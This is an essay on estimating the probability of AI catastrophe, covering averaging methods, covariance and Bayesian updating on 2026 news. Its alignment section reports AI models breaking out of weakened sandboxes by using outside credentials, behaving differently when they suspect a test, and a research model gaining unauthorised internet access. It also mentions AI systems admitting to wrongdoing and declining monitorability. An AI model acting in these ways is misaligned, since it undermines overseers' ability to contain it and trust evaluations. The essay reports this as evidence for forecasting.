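| Claim | 2025 | 2026 | Computed total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% | 42.0% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% | 46.9% |
| Humans would identify a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 30% | 42.2% |

The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 affected two of these in opposite directions. Robins became less confident that intelligence makes AI moral, because AI systems had done things they admitted were wrong. But he became more hopeful that people would stop a dangerous system in time, because companies and officials had reacted to the incidents.

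Robins writes that in 2025 the computed 37.5% "seemed far too high for me", so he discounted it. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters expected no catastrophe, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem worried. The combined factor of 0.09 reduced the estimate to 3.38%.

He called the discounts Bayes factors (likelihood ratios), but those multiply odds, not probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 0.09 would have given 5.1%. The three reasons also overlap, since superforecasters presumably knew about the failed predictions and the developers' confidence.

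The 2025 result also fell within the 1% to 5% range Robins had expected before doing the calculation. His first version discounted a computed 30.6% to 2.76%, close to the middle of that range, and he acknowledged that this could reflect confirmation bias. Any combined discount factor between about 0.03 and 0.16 would have given a result in that range, so the calculation was a weak test of his earlier belief. When he revised the discounts during a debate with Shapira in July 2025, his total rose from 3% to 8%.

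In 2026 Robins dropped the first and third discounts. He now thinks that a record of survival is poor evidence, because nobody would be around to observe an extinction, and that officials' silence never showed they had examined the risk. For the superforecasters, he used a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their median of 0.88% and 40% on his own figure:

0.88% + (42.22% − 0.88%) × 0.4 = 17.42%

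The old discount would have turned 42.2% into 3.8%, and the new weights would have turned the 2025 figure of 37.5% into 15.5%. Robins's new views about AI therefore account for 0.4 to 1.9 points of the 14-point increase, depending on which change we make first. The rest comes from the new way of discounting, as he says. A reader who saw only the two headline numbers could easily conclude that he thought AI had become five times as dangerous in a year.

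Robins's reasons for dropping the two discounts are mostly good, but the 60% weight is, in his words, "largely arbitrary". Changing it by ten percentage points moves the total by about four. He also mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with the same weights gives 4.9% instead of 17.4%.

An ordinary average makes sense for someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the right figure to adopt is the superforecasters' and a 40% chance that it is their own figure. Averaging log odds gives very low or very high estimates more influence, which may suit someone who thinks each estimate captures part of the truth and that its distance from even odds reflects real evidence. Robins says he trusts the superforecasters more than himself, but that doesn't determine which average he should use.

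### What the 0.88% measures

The superforecasters' median is for a different event, the Forecasting Research Institute's global catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies. Robins notes that this is a weaker condition than extinction, so their figure for extinction should be lower. But the institute's definition leaves out a loss of control without mass deaths. Robins discusses narrow and broad definitions of doom without saying which one his 42.2% uses, but the branch where things go badly without a takeover suggests a broad one.

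The dates don't quite match either. The superforecasters' median of 0.88% is for 2050. In his 2025 article, Robins defined "soon" as by 2040, but his calculation gives no deadline for the catastrophe itself. He treats the result as a probability by 2050, which assumes that the catastrophe follows within about a decade. These mismatches hardly matter with an ordinary weighted average, because nearly all of the 17.42% comes from his own figure. Using the superforecasters' 2100 median of 2.4% would have given 18.3%, and even a median of zero would have given 16.9%. With log odds, switching to the 2100 median would raise the result from 4.9% to 8.7%.

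The mismatch matters more for comparisons over time. In 2025 Robins cited 0.12%, the skeptical group's median for 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The change from 0.12% to 0.88% therefore doesn't mean superforecasters became seven times as worried.

It is more useful to find where the superforecasters and Robins disagree. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it came by then. That implies a little over 40% by 2050. If the catastrophe requires AGI, their 0.88% implies a risk of about 2% given AGI's arrival, compared with about 44% for Robins. This calculation is rough, because the milestones and events differ and medians from separate questions needn't fit together. Still, disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains a factor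 of about two in the gap between their estimates, and disagreement about what happens next a factor of about twenty.

This affects how much weight the superforecasters deserve. Robins trusts them less partly because they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That is good evidence that their timelines are too long, but replacing their chance of AGI by 2050 with his 95% raises their catastrophe probability only to about 2%. To justify a higher probability, he needs to argue that they are also wrong about alignment or about how people would respond. He suspects that they are, but the Olympiad result is little evidence of that.

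The superforecasters' figures may deserve the same scrutiny. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% in the 2022 tournament, and the 2.4% from 2026 is barely higher. Yet between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the most common expectation among superforecasters on the panel for AI by 2040 rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The small change in the median could reflect anchoring, though the 2022 and 2026 surveys didn't necessarily include the same people. Forecasters may also expect more powerful AI but think its dangers are more manageable. A forecaster whose total stays the same should be able to say which factor has improved.

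### When to keep an overall judgment

An overall judgment can contain knowledge that the factors leave out. A forecaster may have seen many neat arguments about new technologies fail, or may sense that a model ignores an important route to catastrophe but be unable to name it. The judgment can also expose a mistake. If a forecaster who would have said 5% gets 60% from a table, the first thing to check is whether they entered an input incorrectly.

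Agreement between the two totals can also be reassuring, as Lifland found when his 2022 sum matched his earlier guess. But he knew the guess when he chose the inputs, so the match is much weaker evidence than it would be if someone else had chosen them.

For this reason, a forecaster should make the overall estimate separately, preferably before filling in the table and without looking up the last published total. They should also decide how much weight to give this estimate before seeing the computed total. Otherwise, they can choose the weight that produces the answer they want. If the overall estimate is 15% and the computed total is 27.2%, they can get any figure in between by changing the weight.

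Suppose the forecaster fixed the weight on the overall judgment at 30%. The combined estimate is then 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 27.2% = 23.5%, up from 20.5% before the timelines news. The news raised it by three points instead of 4.3 because the 15% hasn't moved. If the forecaster never reconsiders that 15%, it will reduce the effect of every future piece of news by 30%, including news unrelated to their reason for doubting the table.

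It is better to explain the gap where possible. With the original timelines, the table would give 15% if the chance of hard alignment were 26%. The forecaster can ask whether they believe that 26%, and do the same for the other inputs. If they do think alignment is probably easy, they should change that input and stop giving the overall judgment separate weight, since the table now includes the main reason for it. If no change to the inputs seems right, they may have thought of something the table omits, or they may just be attached to the old number. In that case, it is more honest to report the computed 27.2%, the 23.5% average and the weight than to publish only the average.

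## Averaging when the inputs themselves are uncertain

The three-factor table takes one number for each input, but someone who enters 50% for hard alignment may find 20% or 80% just as easy to defend. Several uncertain inputs produce many possible totals, and reporting a single number requires choosing how to average them. This choice can change the total more than a year of news does. Robins's 17.42% would have been 4.9% with a different average, whereas the timelines forecast that raised early arrival from 40% to 70% increased the table's total by only about a fifth.

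The usual candidates are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. The median is the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values if the number of values is even. To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert each of n probabilities to odds, multiply the odds, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from language models, calls this the log-odds mean, because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

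### Two uncertain factors

Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to happen. Let x be the probability of the first, and y the probability of the second given the first. A forecaster thinks x and y are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

If x and y vary independently, the four equally likely values of their product are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The mean is 25% and the median is 9%. The odds are 1/99, 9/91, 9/91 and 81/19, and their geometric mean is about 0.143, which corresponds to a probability of 12.5%.

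If x and y are always both high or both low, the product is either 1% or 81%, with a mean of 41%. If one is high whenever the other is low, the product is always 9%.

The difference comes from the covariance, which measures how far two quantities tend to be above or below their means at the same time. Writing E for the mean:

cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x]) × (y − E[y])] = E[xy] − E[x] × E[y]

Rearranging gives the mean of the product:

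E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Both means are 50%, so the first term, their product, is 25%. Each value lies 40 points from its mean. If x and y move together, the deviations always have the same sign and multiply to 0.16, so the covariance is 0.16 and the mean of xy is 41%. If they move in opposite directions, the covariance is −0.16 and the mean is 9%. If they are independent, the positive and negative products cancel and the mean is 25%.

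Conditional probabilities allow for dependence between the factors as events, but they don't remove this covariance, which arises when a forecaster could be wrong about both inputs for the same reason, such as misjudging how capable the AI will be. The effect grows with the number of factors. With six factors of this kind, the mean of the product is 1 in 64 if they vary independently and more than 1 in 4 if they all vary together.

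The inputs to the three-factor table are less extreme, but the choice of average still matters. Averaged over arrival date and coordination, the table's risk is 39.6% if alignment is hard and 6.2% if it is easy. Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of hard alignment could be 20% or 80%, and the risk if it is hard could be 19.6% or 59.6%. If these vary independently, the mean total is still 22.9%, but the geometric mean of odds is 20.0% and the median is 16.9%. Reporting the median instead of the mean would lower the estimate by six points, which is more than the timelines forecast added.

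If the two high values occur together, as they easily could for someone unsure whether to trust pessimists in general, the mean rises to 28.9%. Uncertainty about only one of the two inputs would leave the mean at 22.9%, because the total is linear in each.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 Alex Bates, who later built the model of a race between alignment and catastrophe, published the essay "Dissolving AI Risk". Bates had surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking them to assign probabilities to a version of Carlsmith's premises. Bates asked them to assume that somebody builds AGI, and to consider only catastrophes from AI that escapes human control.

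Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking a random respondent's answer to each question and multiplying the answers together. The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds across these forecasts. The ordinary mean was about 9.65%. Roughly half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% of them were at 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where this risk is low.

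Low forecasts are common because one low answer can greatly reduce the product, and no high answer can make up for it. Five answers of 70% multiply to 17%. Cutting one of them to 7% lowers the product to 1.7%, but raising one to 100% only raises it to 24%.

The essay was an entry for a prize from the Future Fund, which had described the probabilities it wanted as fair betting odds. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no role in judging the prize objected that the headline figure wasn't a fair betting price. Suppose you flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, you flip a second coin that has a 99% chance of heads, and if tails, one that has a 1% chance. Before the first flip, the chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%, the mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is about 10% for heads and also about 10% for tails, so the two chances don't add up to 100%.

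Bates replied that the essay used the geometric mean of odds, not of probabilities, and that this gives the correct 50%. But it does so only because 99% and 1% are equally far from even odds. The commenter gave another example, a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, where your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. At the arithmetic mean of 25%, the bet is worth $5 on average, so you should take it. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, at which you would refuse it.

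Bates's own results also show this. In 7.6% of the simulated forecasts, the risk was above 35%. If we treat all the simulated forecasts as possible worlds, then even if the risk is zero in the other worlds, the total is at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7%, which is more than the headline 1.6%.

In the discussion, Bates still weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds but conceded that there might be no principled reason to choose it here. Bates thought it was more important for people to look at the whole distribution. Suppose your house has a 50% yearly chance of fire if a certain electrician wired it, and 1% otherwise. The average may be enough to price insurance for the coming year, but you can't tell from it how valuable it would be to find out who did the wiring.

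That is a good reason to report a distribution, but the survey can't supply the right one. One respondent might answer 50% because they think the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Another might do so because they think alignment is either almost certain to work or almost certain to fail. The survey records both answers as 50%, so the spread of answers measures how much respondents disagree, not how likely we are to live in a safe world.

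The simulation also removed the covariance between answers by drawing each one from a random person, even though people who were optimistic about one question tended to be optimistic about others. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%, although missing answers may account for some of the difference. Bates called the independence assumption the essay's biggest limitation, but didn't think an error of this size undermined an argument about orders of magnitude. However, keeping the answers together nearly doubles the mean, which is the figure that matters for betting.

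The 1.6% was also sensitive to extreme answers. When Bates left them out, as another commenter had suggested, the geometric mean was about 7%.

The essay won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. Schukraft cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Why uncertainty seems to make the world safer

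In 2023 another group turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model in the modeling program Analytica. Users can replace each of the six probabilities with a range of values and widen all six ranges together. With Carlsmith's own inputs, the median catastrophe probability falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the ranges widen. The mean barely changes. It dips slightly because the group kept each input's median fixed instead of its mean.

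The group says that looking only at the median can create the illusion that the less we know about AI, the safer we are. It points out that the effect reverses if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a series of things to go right.

The invented case with two factors shows why. If catastrophe requires two things, each with a probability of 10% or 90%, its mean probability is 25% and its median is 9%. If survival requires two such things instead, those figures apply to survival, so the mean for catastrophe is 75% and the median is 91%. If we knew that every input was exactly 50%, the probability of catastrophe would be 25% in the first model and 75% in the second. Uncertainty about the inputs doesn't change either mean, but it lowers the median in the first model and raises it in the second.

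This reversal comes from changing the model of the world to one in which several safeguards must all work, not from rewording the premises. If x and y are the probabilities of two steps toward catastrophe, the probability of survival is 1 − xy, and its median is 91% whether we describe the model in terms of survival or catastrophe. There is substantive disagreement about AI over which model is closer to the truth, and the choice of average can't settle it.

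Bates had borrowed the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilizations. Uncertainty does change the answer in that case. If our galaxy is equally likely to contain two million other civilizations or none, the mean is a million, but the chance that we are alone is still 50%. The chance that we are alone is the chance that the number falls below one, which a wider range of possible numbers can increase. For AI, we want the probability of a catastrophe, which is the mean of its probability over the possible worlds.

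The Analytica model's stable mean depends on treating the six inputs as independent. The group says the inputs' covariances are probably not zero, but leaves them out. If people who underestimate one premise tend to underestimate the others too, wider ranges would raise the mean, as they did in the invented case when x and y moved together. So uncertainty about the inputs can be a reason for more concern only if the errors are likely to go in the same direction.

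### Which average answers which question

| Question | What to use |
|---|---|
| At what odds should I bet, given my own uncertainty? | The mean of the totals, keeping linked inputs together |
| What should I believe if one forecaster is right and I don't know which? | The mean, weighted by how likely each is to be right |
| What should I believe if the forecasters have the same evidence but read it with some error? | Often the geometric mean of odds |
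| What should I believe if each forecaster has separate evidence? | Multiplied odds, corrected for the shared starting point |
| What does the typical forecaster think? | The median of the forecasters' own totals |

When a single forecaster is unsure of the inputs, taking the mean applies the averaging rule with each possible set of inputs as a case. The easiest way to keep linked inputs together is to write down a few complete sets, such as an optimist's, a pessimist's and one in between. The forecaster then calculates the table's total for each set and averages the totals, weighting each by how plausible its set is.

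Combining several people's forecasts is harder because the right method depends on how they arrived at them. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each method gives exactly the right probability. The mean is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one case applies. The geometric mean of odds is right when the forecasts repeat the same evidence, or when two forecasters have both reported log odds twice as extreme as their separate evidence justifies. When well-calibrated forecasters start from the same probability and update on independent evidence, the rule is:

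combined odds = first forecaster's odds × second forecaster's odds / starting odds

The result can lie outside the range of the forecasts, as it did earlier for two forecasters who both said 70%. It also depends on the probabilities they started with. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts both say 25%. Their combined evidence supports 10% if they started at 50%, but 50% if they started at 10%.

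The same essay argues for the mean as a quick default, because averaging log odds can break the rule that probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging their log odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. Someone who pooled the eight case probabilities in the three-factor table this way would have to rescale them to total 100%.

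On resolved questions, though, the geometric mean of odds has a good record. Across 847 of them on Metaculus, with more weight on recent forecasts, its average squared error was 0.116, against 0.122 for the mean. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log odds, which is the same method, did not consistently beat the mean when combining repeated forecasts by AI, and describes its preference for log odds as "empirical, not formal".

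Nobody can run such a test on forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the choice has to depend on why the forecasters disagree. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had median forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. The mean of these is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. The groups had already shared their evidence, so multiplying their odds would count much of it twice. Since they still disagreed by a factor of more than 150, it seems more likely that one group is badly wrong than that both have made small errors. Someone who can't tell which group is wrong should therefore be closer to 10% than to 1.7%.

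The median describes opinion well because a few extreme answers hardly affect it, but it has to be the median of people's own overall estimates. Almost all of Bates's respondents put the overall risk above 1.6%, so that figure was neither a fair betting price nor the typical respondent's view.

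## A complete update on the news of late 2026

The probability still needs updating after someone chooses an average, because the inputs keep changing. Suppose someone ended August 2026 with the three-factor table and its total of 22.9%. By early December there was news about all three factors, and most of it had more than one reasonable interpretation.

### Timelines

The biggest timelines news was the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher will likely exist in 2027. Their main source was a report that METR had published on November 5, after eleven weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. METR tracked a score that combines many tests of Anthropic's models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the forecast, METR estimated that this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as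 before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was by then responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI had brought progress to roughly 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% in even the forecasters' most aggressive model.

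The strength of a result as evidence depends on how probable it was if arrival was early compared with if arrival was late, so a result with a 4% chance overall may not be overwhelming evidence. Suppose it had a 7% chance if arrival was early and a 2% chance if arrival was late. Someone at 40% for early arrival would have given it a 0.4 × 7% + 0.6 × 2% = 4% chance overall. The likelihood ratio would be only 3.5, which is enough to raise early arrival to 70%. A reader who trusted the forecasters completely would probably go higher, since the table's early period runs to the end of 2030.

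There are also reasons to use a smaller ratio. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the speedup, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable results, so they may reveal little about work that needs judgment. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. Their methods give arrival dates for the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

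Lifland and colleagues also gave opinions on the other two factors, alignment difficulty and coordination. They think companies are not on track to align such an AI, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. The new date doesn't make either opinion more credible, so the person should judge each on its own evidence. The forecasters also want an industry-wide pause. If their warning helped bring one about, the AI would arrive later than they forecast, but the person should not adjust for that until there are signs that a pause is coming.

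### Alignment

On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable, and approved organizations can use it for cybersecurity or biomedical research (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

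The rating had not improved since the release of the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, when Anthropic changed it from "very low" to "low" because disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. It was still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22. Another "low" in November was easy to predict, so it should barely change anyone's estimate.

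It is also an answer to a different question from the one in the table. A model can pose little risk because it is well aligned, because it is too weak to do much harm in secret, or because people would probably stop it in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses all three reasons to support its rating. Only good alignment is evidence that today's methods would work on an AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

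The test results are more informative than the rating. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running a model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Readers who last updated their estimates in August can count the whole improvement over Mythos 5, but almost none of it is new to those who have already accounted for Opus 5.5's good behavior.

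Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved well because it suspected a test. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, a reviewer with access to the model's internal states found that this suspicion had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a fall in sandbox-breaking could be about equally likely whether alignment is hard or easy.

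In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many properties that help people catch misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than expected. This makes clean test results less convincing. It may also raise the table's risks for hard alignment, because a misaligned system is more dangerous if nobody notices what it is doing.

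The release is also evidence about timelines. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. However, the November forecast already relied on METR's report on Anthropic, which covered the same version of the model under another name. Raising the probability of early arrival again because of the release would therefore count some of the evidence twice.

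An optimist could still argue that a much stronger model broke out of its sandbox far less often than an older one, and that this is twice as probable if alignment is easy. A pessimist could give more weight to the model's awareness of tests and the decline in oversight, and conclude that the evidence is twice as probable if alignment is hard.

### Coordination

Nothing in late 2026 came close to strong coordination as the table defines it, so the news matters only as evidence of what may follow.

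After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

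Such talks are more likely if strong coordination is coming, but governments may also hold them to look responsible while continuing to race. They may also be talking because officials have seen alarming evidence, in which case the talks would also be a sign that alignment is hard. Since the September dialogue made further talks likely, the November meeting is weaker evidence than it would have been on its own.

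OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The incident shows that OpenAI's containment had failed. The pause shows that a leading company will stop for a while when something goes wrong, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would stop for long while competitors kept going. In November, OpenAI announced agreements for four outside assessors, including METR, to work inside the company and publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

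*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4. None had become law. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, which is close to what strong coordination would require of the United States. Most measures in one of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would start 18 months after it passed. If it passed in mid-2027, they would start around the end of 2028, perhaps more than a year after the first superhuman AI researcher.

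In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute offers to help companies develop shared technical standards but says it does not seek to impose requirements. Under voluntary rules, companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz objects to one such decision, Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

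Taken together, this news might be twice as likely if coordination turns out to be strong as if it turns out to be weak. A reader who expected at least one binding agreement by December could reasonably see it as bad news.

### The three-step update

Suppose the person chooses likelihood ratios of 3.5 for early arrival, 2 for easy alignment and 2 for strong coordination. These ratios are invented, and none depends on the values of the other factors.

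The timelines news raises the total to 27.2%. At that point, the average risk is 46.8% if alignment is hard and 7.6% if it is easy. The alignment news changes the odds of hard alignment from even to 1 to 2, so its probability falls from 50% to a third:

1/3 × 46.8% + 2/3 × 7.6% = 20.7%

Strong coordination now has a probability of 26%. The average risk is 10.1% with it and 24.4% without it. Doubling the odds of strong coordination raises its probability to 41.3%:

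0.413 × 10.1% + 0.587 × 24.4% = 18.5%

| After the news on | Early arrival | Hard alignment | Strong coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 50% | 32% | 22.9% |
| Timelines | 70% | 50% | 26% | 27.2% |
| Alignment | 70% | 33% | 26% | 20.7% |
| Coordination | 67% | 33% | 41% | 18.5% |

The last step also lowers the probability of early arrival, through the table's link between date and coordination.

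Multiplying the ratios that apply to each case does all three steps at once. For example, early arrival with easy alignment and strong coordination gets 3.5 × 2 × 2 = 14.

| Arrival | Alignment | Coordination | Before | Combined ratio | Product | After | Risk in the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Hard | Weak | 16% | 3.5 | 56% | 14.8% | 60% |
| Early | Hard | Strong | 4% | 7 | 28% | 7.4% | 30% |
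| Early | Easy | Weak | 16% | 7 | 112% | 29.6% | 10% |
| Early | Easy | Strong | 4% | 14 | 56% | 14.8% | 5% |
| Late | Hard | Weak | 18% | 1 | 18% | 4.8% | 40% |
| Late | Hard | Strong | 12% | 2 | 24% | 6.3% | 15% |
| Late | Easy | Weak | 18% | 2 | 36% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Late | Easy | Strong | 12% | 4 | 48% | 12.7% | 2% |
| Total | | | 100% | | 378% | 100% | |

Rescaling the products to total 100%, as in the audit example, gives the new probabilities, and these give a total of 18.5% again.

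The total has fallen by more than four points, but the part from early arrival has risen from 12.6 points to 14.8. Early arrival now accounts for about four fifths of the total, up from just over half. Someone who cares mainly about AI that arrives by 2030 should therefore be more worried than in August, even with these fairly hopeful readings of the alignment and coordination news.

### Other readings of the same news

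In the next table, the timelines ratio stays at 3.5 and the other two ratios vary. "Favors" means a ratio of 2 and "neutral" a ratio of 1.

| | Alignment news favors easy | Neutral | Favors hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination news favors strong | 18.5% | 24.3% | 30.2% |
| Neutral | 20.7% | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Favors weak | 22.3% | 29.3% | 36.3% |

How someone interprets the alignment news changes the total by 12 to 14 points, while how they interpret the coordination news changes it by only 4 to 6. Two people who agree about the timelines and the talks between governments could therefore still disagree about whether the total had fallen to 18.5% or risen to 30.2%. It would be most useful for them to debate why Mythos 5.2 behaved well in its tests.

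The neutral reading of the alignment news seems easiest to defend, because Anthropic's rating did not change and the better behavior came with more awareness of being tested. Combining that reading with the hopeful reading of the coordination news gives a catastrophe probability of 24.3%, slightly above the starting point.

Other adjustments to the 18.5% are smaller. A reader who doubts METR's estimate and uses a timelines ratio of 1.5 instead of 3.5 gets 16.2%. If weaker oversight makes each of the four hard-alignment risks a tenth higher, the total is 19.9%.

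The coordination news may also be more relevant to late arrival, since laws and treaties take time. Suppose the news is twice as probable in the two cases with late arrival and strong coordination as in each of the other six. The total is then 19.1%. The difference from 18.5% is small because the news still makes late arrival more likely, which offsets some of the lost benefit for early arrival.

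### Why the separate changes don't add up

It is tempting to work out what each piece of news would do to the original table and then add the changes. On its own, the timelines news adds 4.3 points to the total and the alignment news subtracts 5.6:

22.9% + 4.3% − 5.6% = 21.6%

Updating the table on both gives 20.7%. Adding the effects of the two separate updates gives a different answer because hard alignment raises the risk by 45 points if arrival is early but by 25.6 if it is late. Lowering the probability of hard alignment from 50% to a third therefore reduces the total by 5.6 points at the original probability of early arrival, but by 6.5 points when that probability is 70%. Adding would be exact only if hard alignment raised the risk by the same number of points at either date.

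Multiplying the proportional changes comes closer here. The timelines news alone multiplies the total by 1.187, and the alignment news alone multiplies it by 0.757:

22.9% × 1.187 × 0.757 = 20.6%

Multiplying works well because easy alignment reduces the risk by a similar proportion at both dates. If AI arrives early, the risk with easy alignment is about a sixth of the risk with hard alignment, and if it arrives late, about a seventh. The alignment news therefore lowers the total risk by about 24% whether it comes before or after the timelines news. If the two fractions were equal, multiplying would give exactly the right answer.

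Multiplying loses its advantage over adding when we include coordination. On its own, the coordination news lowers the total from 22.9% to 20.0%. Adding all three changes gives 18.7%, which is closer to the correct answer of 18.5% than the 18.0% we get by multiplying them.

Multiplying reduces the total too much, mainly because strong coordination halves the risk in the early cases but cuts it by more than 60% in the late ones. The coordination news lowers the original total by 13%, and multiplying uses that figure. Once the timelines news has made early arrival more likely, the coordination news lowers the total by only about 11%. Which shortcut works better depends on the particular risks, and someone who already has the table gains little by using either.

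### Does the order matter?

People who hear the same news in different orders reach the same total if the likelihood ratios are fixed, because each case's probability is multiplied by the same numbers and the order of multiplication makes no difference. Someone who updates first on coordination, then on alignment and finally on timelines goes from 22.9% to 20.0%, then 15.1%, then 18.5%.

However, the size of each step depends on the order. The timelines news adds 4.3 points if it comes first and 3.4 if it comes last. Two people who disagree about how much the November forecast contributed to their totals may just have processed the same news in a different order.

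Overlapping news needs more care. OpenAI's pause followed a containment failure. A reader can count the failure as evidence that alignment is hard and the pause as evidence that coordination will be strong, provided the ratio for the pause measures how much more likely OpenAI was to stop, given the failure, if coordination will be strong than if it will be weak.

Order matters again when someone copies in a published probability instead of using a ratio. If the person updates on coordination and alignment first and then resets early arrival to 70%, using Jeffrey's rule, the average risks at that point are 22.22% for early arrival and 11.05% for late arrival:

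0.7 × 22.22% + 0.3 × 11.05% = 18.9%

The reset discards what the coordination news implied about the arrival date. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown, like the one by Lifland and colleagues, can't replace that information. A reader who wants to copy a probability from such a forecast should enter it first and then update on the coordination news. That order brings the total back to 18.5%.

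## Checking the result and judging someone else's estimate

Someone who used the three-factor table to go from 22.9% to 18.5% can show how much each piece of news contributed to the change. Many published estimates come with much less explanation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction, often 10% or 20% and sometimes far more. A reader of such a figure can ask five questions about it.

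| Question | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| By what date, and given what? | Comparing probabilities of different events |
| Does each factor assume the ones before it? | Multiplying marginal probabilities of linked factors |
| Do the cases add up to 100%, and do their risks average to the total? | Missing or overlapping cases, or a total the person doesn't really believe |
| Which evidence changed each input? | Hidden adjustments and double counting |
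| Is the answer the same if the factors come in another order? | Recording a link in one direction only |

The second question matters even with few factors. In the three-factor table, the marginal probabilities of early arrival, hard alignment and weak coordination are 40%, 50% and 68%. Multiplying them gives 13.6%, but the probability of all three together is 16%, because weak coordination is more likely if AI arrives early. A reader can spot this fault by asking the person how likely weak coordination would be if AI arrived late. If the answer differs from the number they used, the estimate needs separate coordination probabilities for early and late arrival.

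*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* has an example of the third check. An expert puts the probability of some outcome at 10%, then considers a related event and gives new answers that imply 13%. Suppose the expert gives the event a 40% chance, and the outcome a 25% chance if the event happens and 5% if it doesn't. Those answers imply 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 5% = 13%. The four answers are inconsistent, so the expert has to change at least one, but not necessarily the original 10%, since any of the three new answers could be wrong. The mismatch is also useful because it suggests that the event matters to the expert's view.

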